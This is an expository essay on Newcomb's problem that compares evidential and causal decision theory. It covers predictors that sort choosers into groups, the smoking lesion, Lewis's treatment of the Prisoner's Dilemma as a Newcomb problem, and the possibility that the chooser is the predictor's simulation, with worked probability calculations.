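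Neal finds the same flaw in a story that Viger and colleagues tell about Cassandra, their game-show oracle. A single parent takes one box and wins the million. The next contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates have just scoffed at the parent for leaving $1,000 behind. She says Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and mutters that she'd have got nothing if she had taken only that one. The story makes fun of her, but Neal points out that she could have worked out beforehand that the box was empty, because Cassandra knew only that she was a philosophy student, and philosophy students evidently take both boxes. Almost everyone on either side of the dispute would take both boxes in her position.

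The student in the story must not know what philosophy students choose. Neal suggests someone who has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has never heard her classmates discuss the problem. If she thinks of herself as a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what the others choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she may think former intelligence officers are unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without knowing what this one will do.

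The condition holds exactly if the chooser doesn't know her group at all. That is hard to arrange with height or age, but easy with brain volume or a gene variant. Before she chooses, she gives herself a 20 per cent chance of being in the small group. If she takes one box, the chance rises to 110 in 150, or 73 per cent, and if she takes both it falls to 90 in 850, or 11 per cent. Her chance of finding the million is therefore

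0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770 if she takes one box

0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230 if she takes both

On EDT, one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000. On CDT, her act has no effect on her group, so she uses the chance of a million she had beforehand, which is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.139 = 0.311. One-boxing is then worth about $311,000 and two-boxing about $312,000. The two theories disagree even though the predictor has simulated nothing and knows nothing about her reasons.

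They can also disagree if she knows her group but not how its members choose. Her own choice is then a sample of one, so if she takes one box, she should think it a little more likely that others in her group do too, and that the predictor expects it of them. Neal calculates how confident she should be in the prediction when the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 and she starts with no opinion about either group. If the groups are equally large, her confidence should be 0.7. If they make up 80 and 20 per cent of the population, it should be 0.717 if she is in the large group and 0.631 if she is in the small one, because a predictor can be accurate on average while doing badly with a minority. Private knowledge has a similar effect. If she has a trait that the predictor ignores and only a fifth of people share, she may have to lower her confidence to 0.562.

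Real choosers know a great many such things about themselves. Someone who thinks of a clever new argument for taking both boxes may doubt that the predictor could have foreseen it. Neal replies that the predictor can keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that what seems unusual to the chooser is common within her category. He does not claim that the predictor would always succeed.

Neal's condition is stricter than it needs to be, however. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever it raises the chance of the million by more than 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. In the most lopsided case Neal calculates, a chooser with strong prior opinions about the groups should think the prediction right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both. The condition fails badly here, but her chance of the million is still 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she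 takes both, so EDT values one-boxing at $769,000 and two-boxing at $714,000.

### A predictor with more data

In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) derives a formula for this difference in chances. He separates the part of a person that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions. The belief-forming part can be unsure what the deciding part will do, and someone else may be better informed. For instance, a teacher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students may be good at guessing what the next one will say.

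In Hoang's version the predictor starts from the same prior beliefs as the chooser and has all her data, plus some that she lacks. It applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and arrives at a probability ω that she will take one box. It then fills the opaque box with probability ω. The chooser doesn't know ω. Her own probability that she will take one box, p, is her average expectation of it, and σ² is its variance, which measures how far she thinks ω might lie from p. If she takes one box, that is a sign that ω was high, and Hoang proves that

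P(million | one box) = p + σ²/p

P(million | two boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference is σ²/(p(1 − p)). She should therefore prefer one box if and only if

small prize / large prize ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

The right-hand side compares the predictor's extra information with the chooser's uncertainty about herself. If the predictor has only the data she has, she already knows ω, so σ² is zero and she prefers both boxes. If she thinks the predictor is nearly certain about her, one way or the other, the right-hand side is close to 1 and she prefers one box.

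With the usual prizes, the predictor needs very little extra information. A chooser who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both should take one if she expects ω to differ from 50 per cent by about 1.6 percentage points. If the predictor fills the box with probability 0.05 for Neal's large group and 0.55 for the small one, then p is 0.15 and σ² is 0.04. The chance of the million is then 0.417 for someone who takes one box and 0.103 for someone who takes both. The difference is 0.314, far more than the 0.001 needed to justify taking one box.

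Despite his title, Hoang defines a "counterfactual" preference by expectations conditional on the act, as EDT does. His theorem therefore shows when EDT recommends taking one box. It gives a causal decision theorist no reason to take one box, since her act does not change ω. Hoang also assumes that the predictor knows everything the chooser knows, but a predictor that sorts people by height and birthplace does not know what the chooser has been thinking for the last hour. He expects the general pattern to hold when each knows things the other doesn't, but he has not proved this.

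### An experiment with an invented program

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported an experiment of this kind in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). According to Neal, 40 people first answered several dozen questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. They then heard that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in one last problem. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. The experimenters said that 92 per cent of those who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17 per cent of those who took both. Given those figures, the expected value under EDT is 230 points for taking only the second box and 62.5 for taking both. Twenty-six of the 40 people (65 per cent) took only the second box.

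There was no such program, but the experimenters later looked for a simple rule for predicting the choices from the earlier answers. They found one that correctly classified 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they come from the same 40 people used to find the rule. Still, they suggest that a real program could have done better than chance.

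Neal doesn't count this as a true Newcomb problem. The claimed accuracy was 92 per cent for one act and 83 per cent for the other, which he considers a minor flaw. He thinks it more serious that the prize was worth only about a dollar. People may have cared about something other than the money, and they had little reason to question the claims or think for long. Nobody knows whether they believed that the success rates applied to them personally. Ahmed has a different objection. He suspects they thought the program had detected what caused their initial inclinations. If so, anyone who noticed her own inclination would learn nothing more about the prediction from her choice, and she should take both boxes according to EDT too. Neal sees little evidence that they thought this.

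The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is more generous in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, part of a commentary on Ahmed's book. He thinks it is enough for people to believe that somebody has predicted their choice, and these people arguably did. He proposes a better test, in which you take a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes and are told that you faced the same choice yesterday. If you took one box then, the large prize is there today. Schwarz thinks that if paid actors helped make the story convincing, many people would be more than 80 per cent confident that it was true.

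Shafir and Tversky thought that taking one box was a mistake, and they attributed it to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something that they know they cannot. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, more people cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had done than when they knew, whether the other player had cooperated or defected. Some one-boxers may likewise want both boxes whenever they imagine that the opaque box is full, or that it is empty, and prefer one box only when they imagine neither. But the experiment cannot distinguish them from people who calculated as EDT recommends. The majority for one box is also not very stable. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer studies of people without training in philosophy. Most of them took one box in the first study and both boxes in the second, and the paper attributes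 the change to the second study's story, which did more to rule out backward causation.

### The smoking lesion

Most people find it easier to reason about common causes when nobody is making predictions. In the smoking lesion problem, Susan enjoys smoking and knows that smokers get cancer more often only because a lesion, like the one in Sjölander's story, causes both smoking and cancer. She would much rather avoid cancer than smoke. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, and CDT recommends this too. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion.

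Defenders of EDT usually answer with the tickle defence, which applies to Susan a point Nozick admitted about the man who already knows that he prefers academic life. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a desire to, a "tickle", and Susan can feel whether she has it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people with the tickle have the lesion, and that 60 of the 100 smoke. If the lesion affects smoking only through the tickle, about 48 of the 60 smokers and 32 of the 40 abstainers have the lesion, which is 80 per cent of each group. Once Susan has noticed the tickle, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke.

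This defence assumes that the lesion works through desire and that Susan knows what she desires. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that in that case Susan really chooses whether to try to smoke, and trying is no sign of the lesion. Schwarz accepts this answer but doubts the second assumption. Decision theory asks people to do what is best given their actual desires, and they can do that without being able to list them. Ahmed suggests that Susan would learn what she desires while deliberating, as she became confident that she was going to smoke. Schwarz answers that by the time she is certain, she has already decided, and until then smoking would still be bad news.

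He offers a version of the case in which the lesion, now a gene, produces a desire so overwhelming that those who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that. If you abstain, you can be confident that you are healthy, so EDT tells you to give up a harmless pleasure. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent, and it is a lot to assume that you can't tell whether you would accept cancer for the sake of a cigarette.

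In Neal's version, the lesion does not affect desires. Everyone wants to smoke, but wants even more to avoid cancer, and everyone knows that smoking and cancer are correlated. In a randomized trial, people assigned to smoke got no more cancer than people assigned not to. Interviews show no difference between smokers and abstainers in what they want or believe, so the lesion must affect how they make decisions. People with the lesion tend to follow CDT and smoke, while people without it tend to follow EDT and abstain. Susan feels no tickle that could indicate, before she decides, that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend that she not smoke.

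Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd, because a lesion that makes people smoke would also have to affect people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them EDT and CDT lead to the same choice. Neal answers by making the correlation common knowledge. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that rational people all use the same decision rule, so no lesion could change which rule they use. But decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that careful people do use different rules, and at least one side must be mistaken.

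Neal thinks that Susan should smoke in this version too. He imagines noticing that people whose decisions strike you as rational get cancer more often, perhaps because some gene affects both. He argues that you would hardly try to protect yourself by making decisions you consider irrational. This is persuasive to someone who already thinks smoking is rational. But a convinced follower of EDT thinks abstaining is rational, so she would not feel that she was protecting herself by acting irrationally.

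The two sides also disagree about why smoking seems so obviously right in the original case. Neal suspects that people approve of it because they see that smoking does no harm, and that the tickle defence is an afterthought. If he is right, the same judgement should carry over to his version and to a predictor that sorts people into groups. Defenders of EDT can say that people imagine Susan already craving a cigarette, and that without the craving there is no reason to trust the judgement. But most people seem to approve of Susan's smoking as soon as they hear that it is harmless, without asking what she can feel, which favours Neal's explanation.

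### Testing for the gene

In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010), John Pollock argued that one should ask how the predictor makes its predictions, and that the answer supports a form of CDT. In one of his examples, which Neal discusses, the predictor relies on a gene with a "one-box" and a "two-box" variant, and puts the million in the opaque box only for people with the one-box variant. You can take a test to learn which variant you have, which costs $500 in one version of the example. Whatever the result, you would then know what was in the opaque box and take both boxes. Pollock concludes that you should take both without the test and save the $500.

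The argument resembles one about a friend who has looked into the opaque box. As Schwarz puts it, you know that if you had certain information, you would rationally prefer both boxes. Ahmed rejects the inference because your choice is a sign of what the box contains before the test, but not afterwards. You therefore face two different problems, and it may be rational to take one box in the first and both in the second. He says that anyone who insists this change makes a practical difference only if you also learn something about causes is assuming that EDT is false.

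Ahmed is right that the argument doesn't refute EDT from premises its defenders must accept, but it does show what the theory commits them to. Suppose that the two variants are equally common and that nine in ten people choose in line with theirs. Without the test, one-boxing is worth $900,000 on EDT. If taking the test is not evidence of either variant, someone who takes it has an even chance of the million and then takes both boxes, so taking the test is worth $501,000. An evidential decision theorist should therefore refuse the test even if it is free, and would pay up to $399,000 to avoid it.

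Neal makes the opposite complaint. He says that in his smoking story EDT would have Susan pay for a test and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. This can happen if paying is itself a good sign. Causal decision theorists never pay for such a test, so a person who does is probably an evidential decision theorist. In the gene story, she would then probably have the one-box variant. If paying were as good a sign as one-boxing, it would be worth $900,500, and she would buy a result that could not change what she did next. Either way, EDT values the test for what taking or refusing it indicates about her genes. Ahmed can accept this, but it is harder to accept than the advice to take one box.

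Pollock at first supposed that the gene influences only people who haven't thought the problem through, so anyone who has will take both boxes and win $501,000 on average. Neal objects that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, in which a person who takes both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, however carefully she has thought. Pollock later allowed for a predictor that is right about careful thinkers too, but said that their choices would then not be voluntary. Neal finds this strange, because a property that determines what you do does so whether or not a predictor uses it.

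Neal prefers a story that doesn't rely on a single gene. Norwegians and Italians settled a town, and their descendants differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. Some of these differences affect how people approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, but you don't know whether it uses church membership lists, library loans, restaurant bills or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected with the prediction, you would see that you should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke. Since this is true of every possible connection, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know which connection is the real one. He suggests that one-boxers resist this conclusion because there are too many possible connections to picture.

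Ahmed's objection applies here too, because your ignorance of the connection makes your choice a sign of the prediction. But in this town, your reason for taking one box and giving up $1,000 would be that people who do so tend to have the right library record, even though your own record will be the same whatever you choose. Neal's case for two boxes is strong against a predictor of this kind. He doesn't extend it to a predictor that is almost never wrong, which he thinks would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts.

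## Another person in the same position as the predictor

A predictor that sorts people into groups needs data on many of them. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued that one other person who faces the same choice as you can take the predictor's place, even if she has no data and isn't trying to predict anything.

In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two of you sit apart and cannot communicate. Each of you can take a thousand dollars from a transparent box or leave it there. If you leave yours, you get no reward for it, but she receives a million dollars, and if she leaves hers, you receive a million. Your payoffs are these:

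| | She leaves her thousand | She takes her thousand |
|---|---|---|
| You leave yours | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take yours | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each of you gets $1,000 more by taking the money, whatever the other does, but you would both be far better off if you both left it. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis concluded that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

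### From a prediction to a replica

Lewis describes your situation in three conditions. First, you can take a thousand dollars or leave it. Second, you may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it. Third, you get the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves her thousand. Newcomb's problem has the same first two conditions, but its third is that you get the million if and only if somebody predicts that you will leave your thousand. Lewis then removes from this third condition whatever makes no difference to your decision.

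The prediction doesn't have to be made before the choice. People also use "predict" when a new theory implies facts that scientists had already observed. Making the prediction in advance is a good way to ensure that your choice can't affect it, but it isn't the only way. A week after you choose, a stranger could predict your choice from your old school reports, without learning what you did, and your problem would be the same.

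Nobody has to believe the prediction either. A computer could run a test and trigger a machine to put the million in the box, or people could fill the box according to the test's result without suspecting that it had anything to do with your choice. The predictor can be reduced to what Lewis calls a "potentially predictive process", whose outcome could justify a prediction that you will leave the thousand, whether or not anyone makes that prediction.

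David Lewis thinks the best way to predict a choice is to simulate it. To predict whether you will take the thousand, a predictor can make a replica of you, put it in a replica of your situation and watch what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Replicas vary in reliability, but even a poor one may have some predictive power. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as your fellow prisoner. You and she may decide alike because you are both rational, or because you are prone to the same mistakes. If her choice is any guide to yours, the third condition of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case of the third condition of Newcomb's problem.

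The other person is a simulation of you only in a loose sense, since she goes through her own deliberation. But for the argument to work, her choice and yours only have to be evidence of each other. On Lewis's account, then, a correlation is enough for prediction, provided that your choice doesn't influence the predictive process.

### How reliable the replica must be

Lewis measures the replica by its average estimated reliability. Let A be your probability that the two of you decide alike given that you take the thousand, and B the same probability given that you leave it. He averages the two. On EDT,

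V(leave) = B × 1,000,000

V(take) = (1 − A) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

so leaving the money is better when A + B − 1 is greater than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Writing r for that ratio, the condition is

(A + B) / 2 > (1 + r) / 2

With these prizes the average must exceed 0.5005, the same threshold as before, but A and B no longer have to be equal. Neal considers a case in which the prediction is right for 20 per cent of those who take one box and 90 per cent of those who take both. The average is 0.55, and the expected value under EDT is $200,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. He wonders whether people who call themselves followers of EDT would give up a certain $1,000 when they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the other box is empty. He suspects that more of them would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same probabilities. If so, real people don't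 treat the two problems as the same, even if rational people should.

Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the replica was, even if he were certain that the other prisoner would decide as he did. He accepts that people who leave their thousand will probably get their million. But he reasons, as two-boxers do about the contents of the box, that whatever the other prisoner chooses, he will be a thousand richer if he takes it. Someone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable, but takes the thousand when the other prisoner is just as reliable a guide to her choice, has to find a relevant difference between the cases.

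Lewis also hoped to answer people who refuse to learn anything about rationality from "goofball cases". He says Prisoner's Dilemmas are deplorably common in real life. They are, but in few of them is the other person's cooperation worth a thousand times as much as taking the money. If taking the money were worth half as much as the other person's cooperation, the average reliability would have to exceed 0.75, and most strangers are not such good replicas of each other. Lewis allows that below the threshold everyone should take the money, though he would still call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem. But if most everyday dilemmas are like this, EDT and CDT agree about what to do in them.

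### What Alice learns from her own choice

Neal uses the example of two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, to work out how alike two people must be when the stakes are a thousand to one. Each has authorised a payment of $1 million to the other, and both will leave the country as soon as the money arrives. On the last morning, each learns that she can replace her payment with one of $1,000 to herself. Neither cares about the other, and they will never meet again. Cooperating means leaving the payment alone, and defecting means replacing it.

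Alice thinks of Sue and herself as typical members of a population of embezzlers, an unknown fraction q of whom would cooperate. She describes her uncertainty about q by a Beta(a, a) distribution, which is centred on one half and narrows as a increases. This is roughly what she would believe after seeing 2a embezzlers in this situation, half of whom cooperated. With a = 1, every value of q is equally likely.

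Her own decision counts as one more observation. If she cooperates, her distribution becomes Beta(a + 1, a), and the probability that Sue cooperates becomes

(a + 1) / (2a + 1) = 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2)

If she defects, the probability falls by the same amount. EDT recommends cooperating when the difference between the two probabilities, 2/(4a + 2), is more than 0.001, which is true when a is below about 500.

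| a | Chance that Sue cooperates if Alice does | The same if Alice defects | Value of cooperating (EDT) | Value of defecting (EDT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.476 | $523,810 | $477,190 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.498 | $502,488 | $498,512 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | $500,250 | $500,750 |

So unless Alice's knowledge of people like herself is equivalent to about a thousand observations, EDT recommends that she cooperate. This is true however the observations are split, because with a Beta(a, b) distribution the difference between the two probabilities is 1/(a + b + 1), which depends only on the number of observations. Suppose she has the equivalent of 900 observations, and 850 of them are defections. If she cooperates, she has a 94 per cent chance of leaving with nothing, but EDT still recommends it because the expected payoff is $56,604, compared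 with $56,494 for defecting.

The calculation requires almost no resemblance between the two women. Sue could have a different temperament and upbringing, so long as Alice regards them both as typical of the same population. The calculation does depend on Alice not knowing how that population behaves. If she knew that its members choose independently with probability q, her own choice would give her no evidence about Sue's, even if their decisions had common causes.

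The tickle defence here would be that Alice can notice any inclination to take the $1,000 that she shares with Sue. Ahmed replies that what they share may be a chancy process of deliberation, whose result Alice can discover only by deciding. This is a good reply, but Neal finds it odd coming from Ahmed, who dismissed as absurd the idea of a smoking lesion that affects how people decide. If a shared way of deliberating can defeat the tickle defence for Alice, it should also be able to defeat it for Susan.

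### One prediction for everybody

Sue's choice is no more a prediction about Alice than about any other embezzler of the same type. Neal isolates this feature in his "impersonal Newcomb problem". The predictor estimates the fraction q of a population that would take one box by watching a sample of people choose. It puts the million in everyone's opaque box if q is above one half and leaves everyone's empty if q is below one half. You are told a number R and know that q is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

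This predictor is right about everyone who makes the majority choice and wrong about everyone else, like the one that always expects two-boxing. The difference is that you don't know which choice it expects. Suppose you think the two values of q equally likely and regard yourself as typical, so that your probability of taking one box is R if q = R and 1 − R if q = 1 − R. By Bayes' rule, if you take one box,

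P(million | one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

By the same reasoning, if you take both boxes, the probability that the box is empty is R. EDT therefore treats this like the standard problem. With R = 0.8, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. CDT recommends both boxes, because your choice has no effect on the sample.

For a hundred people, the outcomes with R = 0.8 are these:

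| | Most people take one box | Most people take both |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 80 people with $1,000,000 each | 20 people with nothing |
| Two-boxers | 20 people with $1,001,000 each | 80 people with $1,000 each |

In either column, the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Yet each two-boxer expected the opaque box to be empty, and each one-boxer expected it to hold a million. Both reasoned well when they inferred the majority's choice from their own. Since either everyone in this population gets the million or no one does, no one-boxer can ask a two-boxer why she isn't rich.

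Adding the columns together produces Simpson's paradox again, with whole populations in place of groups. Over many populations, half of each kind, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. A defender of EDT can point out that these averages match EDT's figures, but taking one box doesn't move anyone into a population of one-boxers.

The counterfactuals also favour two-boxing more clearly than they do with a brain scan. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto. If you had chosen differently, the people in the sample would still have chosen as they did. Backtracking hardly changes this. Even if you would have chosen differently only if you had been a different sort of person, it doesn't follow that most of Toronto would have been different too. For that, we would have to backtrack to something that shaped the whole city, such as its climate, which Neal mentions as one of countless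 possible common causes. So your choice can be strong evidence about the prediction even though the prediction would have been the same if you had chosen differently.

The set-up is harder to arrange than it looks, because there is only one category and you know you are in it. You must have no idea what the others in it choose and no reason to think you are unusual. Neal suggests using a population that people know very little about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

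Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is more like this problem than like the standard Newcomb's problem. If embezzlers from a single population are paired at random, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than defectors. Cooperators can do better on average if there are several populations with different rates of cooperation and people meet only members of their own population. Even then, Alice can't choose her population, so under CDT she should still defect. It remains uncomfortable that two people who defect get $1,000 each when they could have had a million each. Neal attributes this discomfort to morality, since Alice and Sue are assumed not to care about each other and most people can't help thinking that they should.

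Neal uses voting to separate the two. In a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes, your own yes vote is a sign that many others will vote yes, so under EDT even a purely selfish supporter may have reason to vote. Under CDT, she should stay at home if voting is more than a trivial inconvenience, because one vote almost never changes the result. Now suppose you are a conscientious person who supports the liberal candidate in an election, though most conscientious people are conservatives. You think your decision whether to vote is evidence of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. Under EDT, you should then stay at home, because your voting would be a sign of a high conservative turnout. Neal calls this reasoning bizarre. The same reasoning favoured voting in the referendum, where it happened to agree with the feeling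 that one should do one's part.

### Bermúdez's objection

Bermúdez denies that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. He argues that Lewis must assume the prisoners are confident that they are good replicas of each other. But then they can't take seriously the two outcomes in which one takes the thousand and the other leaves it. A Prisoner's Dilemma needs all four outcomes to be real possibilities, so prisoners who are alike enough for a Newcomb problem are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

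The simplest reply to Bermúdez is that Lewis's argument requires very little similarity between the two players. When Alice starts with no opinion about q, the probability that she and Sue choose differently is one third, and EDT still recommends cooperating by a wide margin. Nothing in her problem is impossible or even unusual. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also rejects Bermúdez's argument as unsound and sides with Lewis.

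The objection has more force against near-perfect replicas, such as the twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma that Nozick described in 1969. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review of a book with the same title, Schmidt-Petri answers that most people already think rational players can reach only one of the four outcomes, mutual defection. Nobody infers from this that they aren't playing a game. Bermúdez could respond that the players rule out the other three outcomes by reasoning about all four, whereas twins rule out two of the four before they start reasoning. But a twin can still ask what she would get if she took the thousand while her sister left hers. The dominance argument uses the answer, $1,001,000, and doesn't require her to think this outcome at all likely.

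Bermúdez later added that players in the Dilemma choose strategically, each without knowing what the other will do, while Newcomb's predictor practically knows what the chooser will do and has no stake in the outcome. Neal considers this a dispute about terminology, since the distinction doesn't tell Alice and Sue what to do or show that EDT and CDT agree about their case. He is right about the decision. It depends on Alice's payoffs, her probabilities and what she can influence, and whether Sue wants anything matters only if it affects one of these.

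The philosopher J. Howard Sobel made the narrower objection that two prisoners can be nearly certain to choose alike without either choice being evidence of the other. Suppose Alice is 98 per cent sure that she will cooperate and, on separate grounds, 98 per cent sure that Sue will. She should then be about 96 per cent sure that they will match. But the chance that Sue cooperates is 0.98 whether Alice cooperates or defects, so the average estimated reliability is (0.98 + 0.02)/2 = 0.5, and Alice should defect according to both EDT and CDT. Levi found the same gap between a predictor's overall accuracy and its accuracy for each act. Sobel's objection means that a prisoner who expects her partner to do as she does must also ask whether she would still expect a match if she chose the other way. It doesn't refute Lewis, whose measure already takes the two acts separately.

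## A predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts

A fellow prisoner is at best a rough replica of you, since she has her own memories and temperament. A predictor could do better by simulating your deliberation step by step, which Lewis considered the best way to predict a choice. In Neal's version, the predictor scans your brain and body in great detail while you wait in an examination room. Before you enter the room where you decide, it runs the simulation on a computer, faster than real life, and fills the opaque box according to what the simulated chooser does. If no computer is fast enough, the predictor could slow you down on the way by placing you in a strong gravitational field, which is physically possible but utterly impractical.

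The predictor must also measure the room where you will deliberate. What you see and touch affects what you think, so the simulation has to include the furniture, the paper and the pencil. The room must be sealed off too, or a noise from the street might reach you but not the simulation. Computing may be less of an obstacle than measuring. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), predicting a person's choices takes only slightly more computing power than the person uses to make them.

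### Whether near-perfect prediction needs a simulation

Much cruder methods can beat chance, though the two examples here fall far short of 99.99 per cent accuracy. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds in advance, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60 per cent of the time. Aaronson once wrote a program that guessed whether a user would next press G or H, using only patterns in the earlier key presses, and it regularly reached about 70 per cent accuracy.

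Neal thinks that only a simulation could be that accurate. Sorting people into finer categories improves the predictions for a while. But once the categories depend on the strengths of individual synapses, nobody the predictor has studied is much like you, and statistics about other people no longer help. The predictor would have to know how brains work and calculate what yours will do. Some choices also depend on accidents, and you might decide differently because an old memory came to mind or your pencil broke during a calculation. To predict such a choice, the predictor would have to follow your thoughts up to the accident and past it. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, had already challenged anyone who takes near-perfect prediction seriously to suggest how else it could work without backward causation.

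Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that you can base your choice on anything you like. In his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the predictor's pompous manner reminds a chooser of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once scolded him for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar" and gets 27. Since 27 is odd, and opening only one box would also be odd, he opens one. A predictor could hardly foresee this without knowing about the camp. Aaronson therefore calls the prediction "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can reliably predict this choice can predict everything else about you. He borrows the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class.

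Readers of the post objected that only a small part of the brain may matter to the choice, and that people have limited powers of thought and can't base a decision on just anything. Aaronson replied that the predictor has to foresee only the choice and whatever might affect it, which is much less than everything about you. If someone made up her mind about Newcomb's problem years ago, the predictor may not need to know about her childhood. One reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor would only have to check whether you had heard of it and agreed with it.

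Whether near-perfect accuracy requires simulation therefore depends on how many people are hard to predict. Suppose the predictor is always right about people with settled views and, without a simulation, can only guess about the rest. If the rest are a fraction h of all choosers, its accuracy is 1 − h/2. It can reach 0.9999 without simulation if at most one chooser in 5,000 is hard to predict. Neal is probably right that more people than that would waver if they had plenty of time to think, but a predictor that could pick its players might avoid them.

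Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* offers a more general argument, based on an approach to physics that does not explain everything in terms of initial conditions and laws of motion. It equates free will with the capacity to create knowledge. Nobody can have a piece of knowledge before someone creates it, so to find out what a creative chooser will decide, a predictor must run a process that creates the same knowledge. That process is a simulation of the chooser. Nobody could have predicted the simulation's choice either, and that choice determines what goes into the boxes.

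The argument works only if the knowledge is new to the predictor as well as to the chooser. A chess teacher who sets a well-known problem can foresee which move a good pupil will find, even if the pupil has never seen the position. The arguments for taking one box or two are also well known, so most choosers who discover one are rediscovering it. A predictor would need to simulate a chooser who thinks of an argument that is new to everybody. Even then, if the chooser is a program, the predictor might be able to prove what the program will do without running it.

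### You may be the simulation

If the predictor does simulate you, the simulated chooser also seems to be standing in front of two boxes, wondering what to do. Neal and Aaronson independently concluded that you cannot tell whether you are the flesh-and-blood chooser or the simulated one. Pinching yourself doesn't help, because the simulated chooser would feel a pinch too. If you are the simulated chooser, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and your decision will cause it to put in a million dollars or nothing, through ordinary causation that runs forwards in time.

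Neal wrote a paper on the idea around 1986, but the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected it. He finds it strange that other writers, including Lewis, proposed detailed simulations of the chooser without noticing that the chooser might be one of those simulations.

To work out what you should do, assume that you are equally likely to be the real chooser or the simulated one, and that in either case you want the real chooser to get as much money as possible. Neal sets out what the real chooser receives:

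| | You are real, and the simulated chooser takes one box | You are real, and the simulated chooser takes both | You are simulated, and the real chooser takes one box | You are simulated, and the real chooser takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

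Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by $1,000 if you are real but worse by a million if you are simulated. On CDT, the expected gain from taking one box is

½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

The predictor's accuracy R doesn't appear in this calculation, because the gain in each half of the table is the same whatever the other chooser does.

For EDT, the other chooser's likely choice does matter. She does the same as you with probability R, so if you take one box, the four columns have probabilities R/2, (1 − R)/2, R/2 and (1 − R)/2. If you take both, they have probabilities (1 − R)/2, R/2, (1 − R)/2 and R/2. Therefore

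V(one box) = 1,000,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R)/2

V(two boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − R)/2 + 1,000R

and the difference is 999,000R. With R = 0.9999, one-boxing is better by about $998,900.

This is almost exactly twice the figure for CDT, because EDT also counts what your decision indicates about the other chooser's. If you both take one box, the real chooser gets $999,000 (2 × $499,500) more than if you both take two. When R is ½, your choice is no evidence about the other chooser's, and the figure is $499,500 under both theories.

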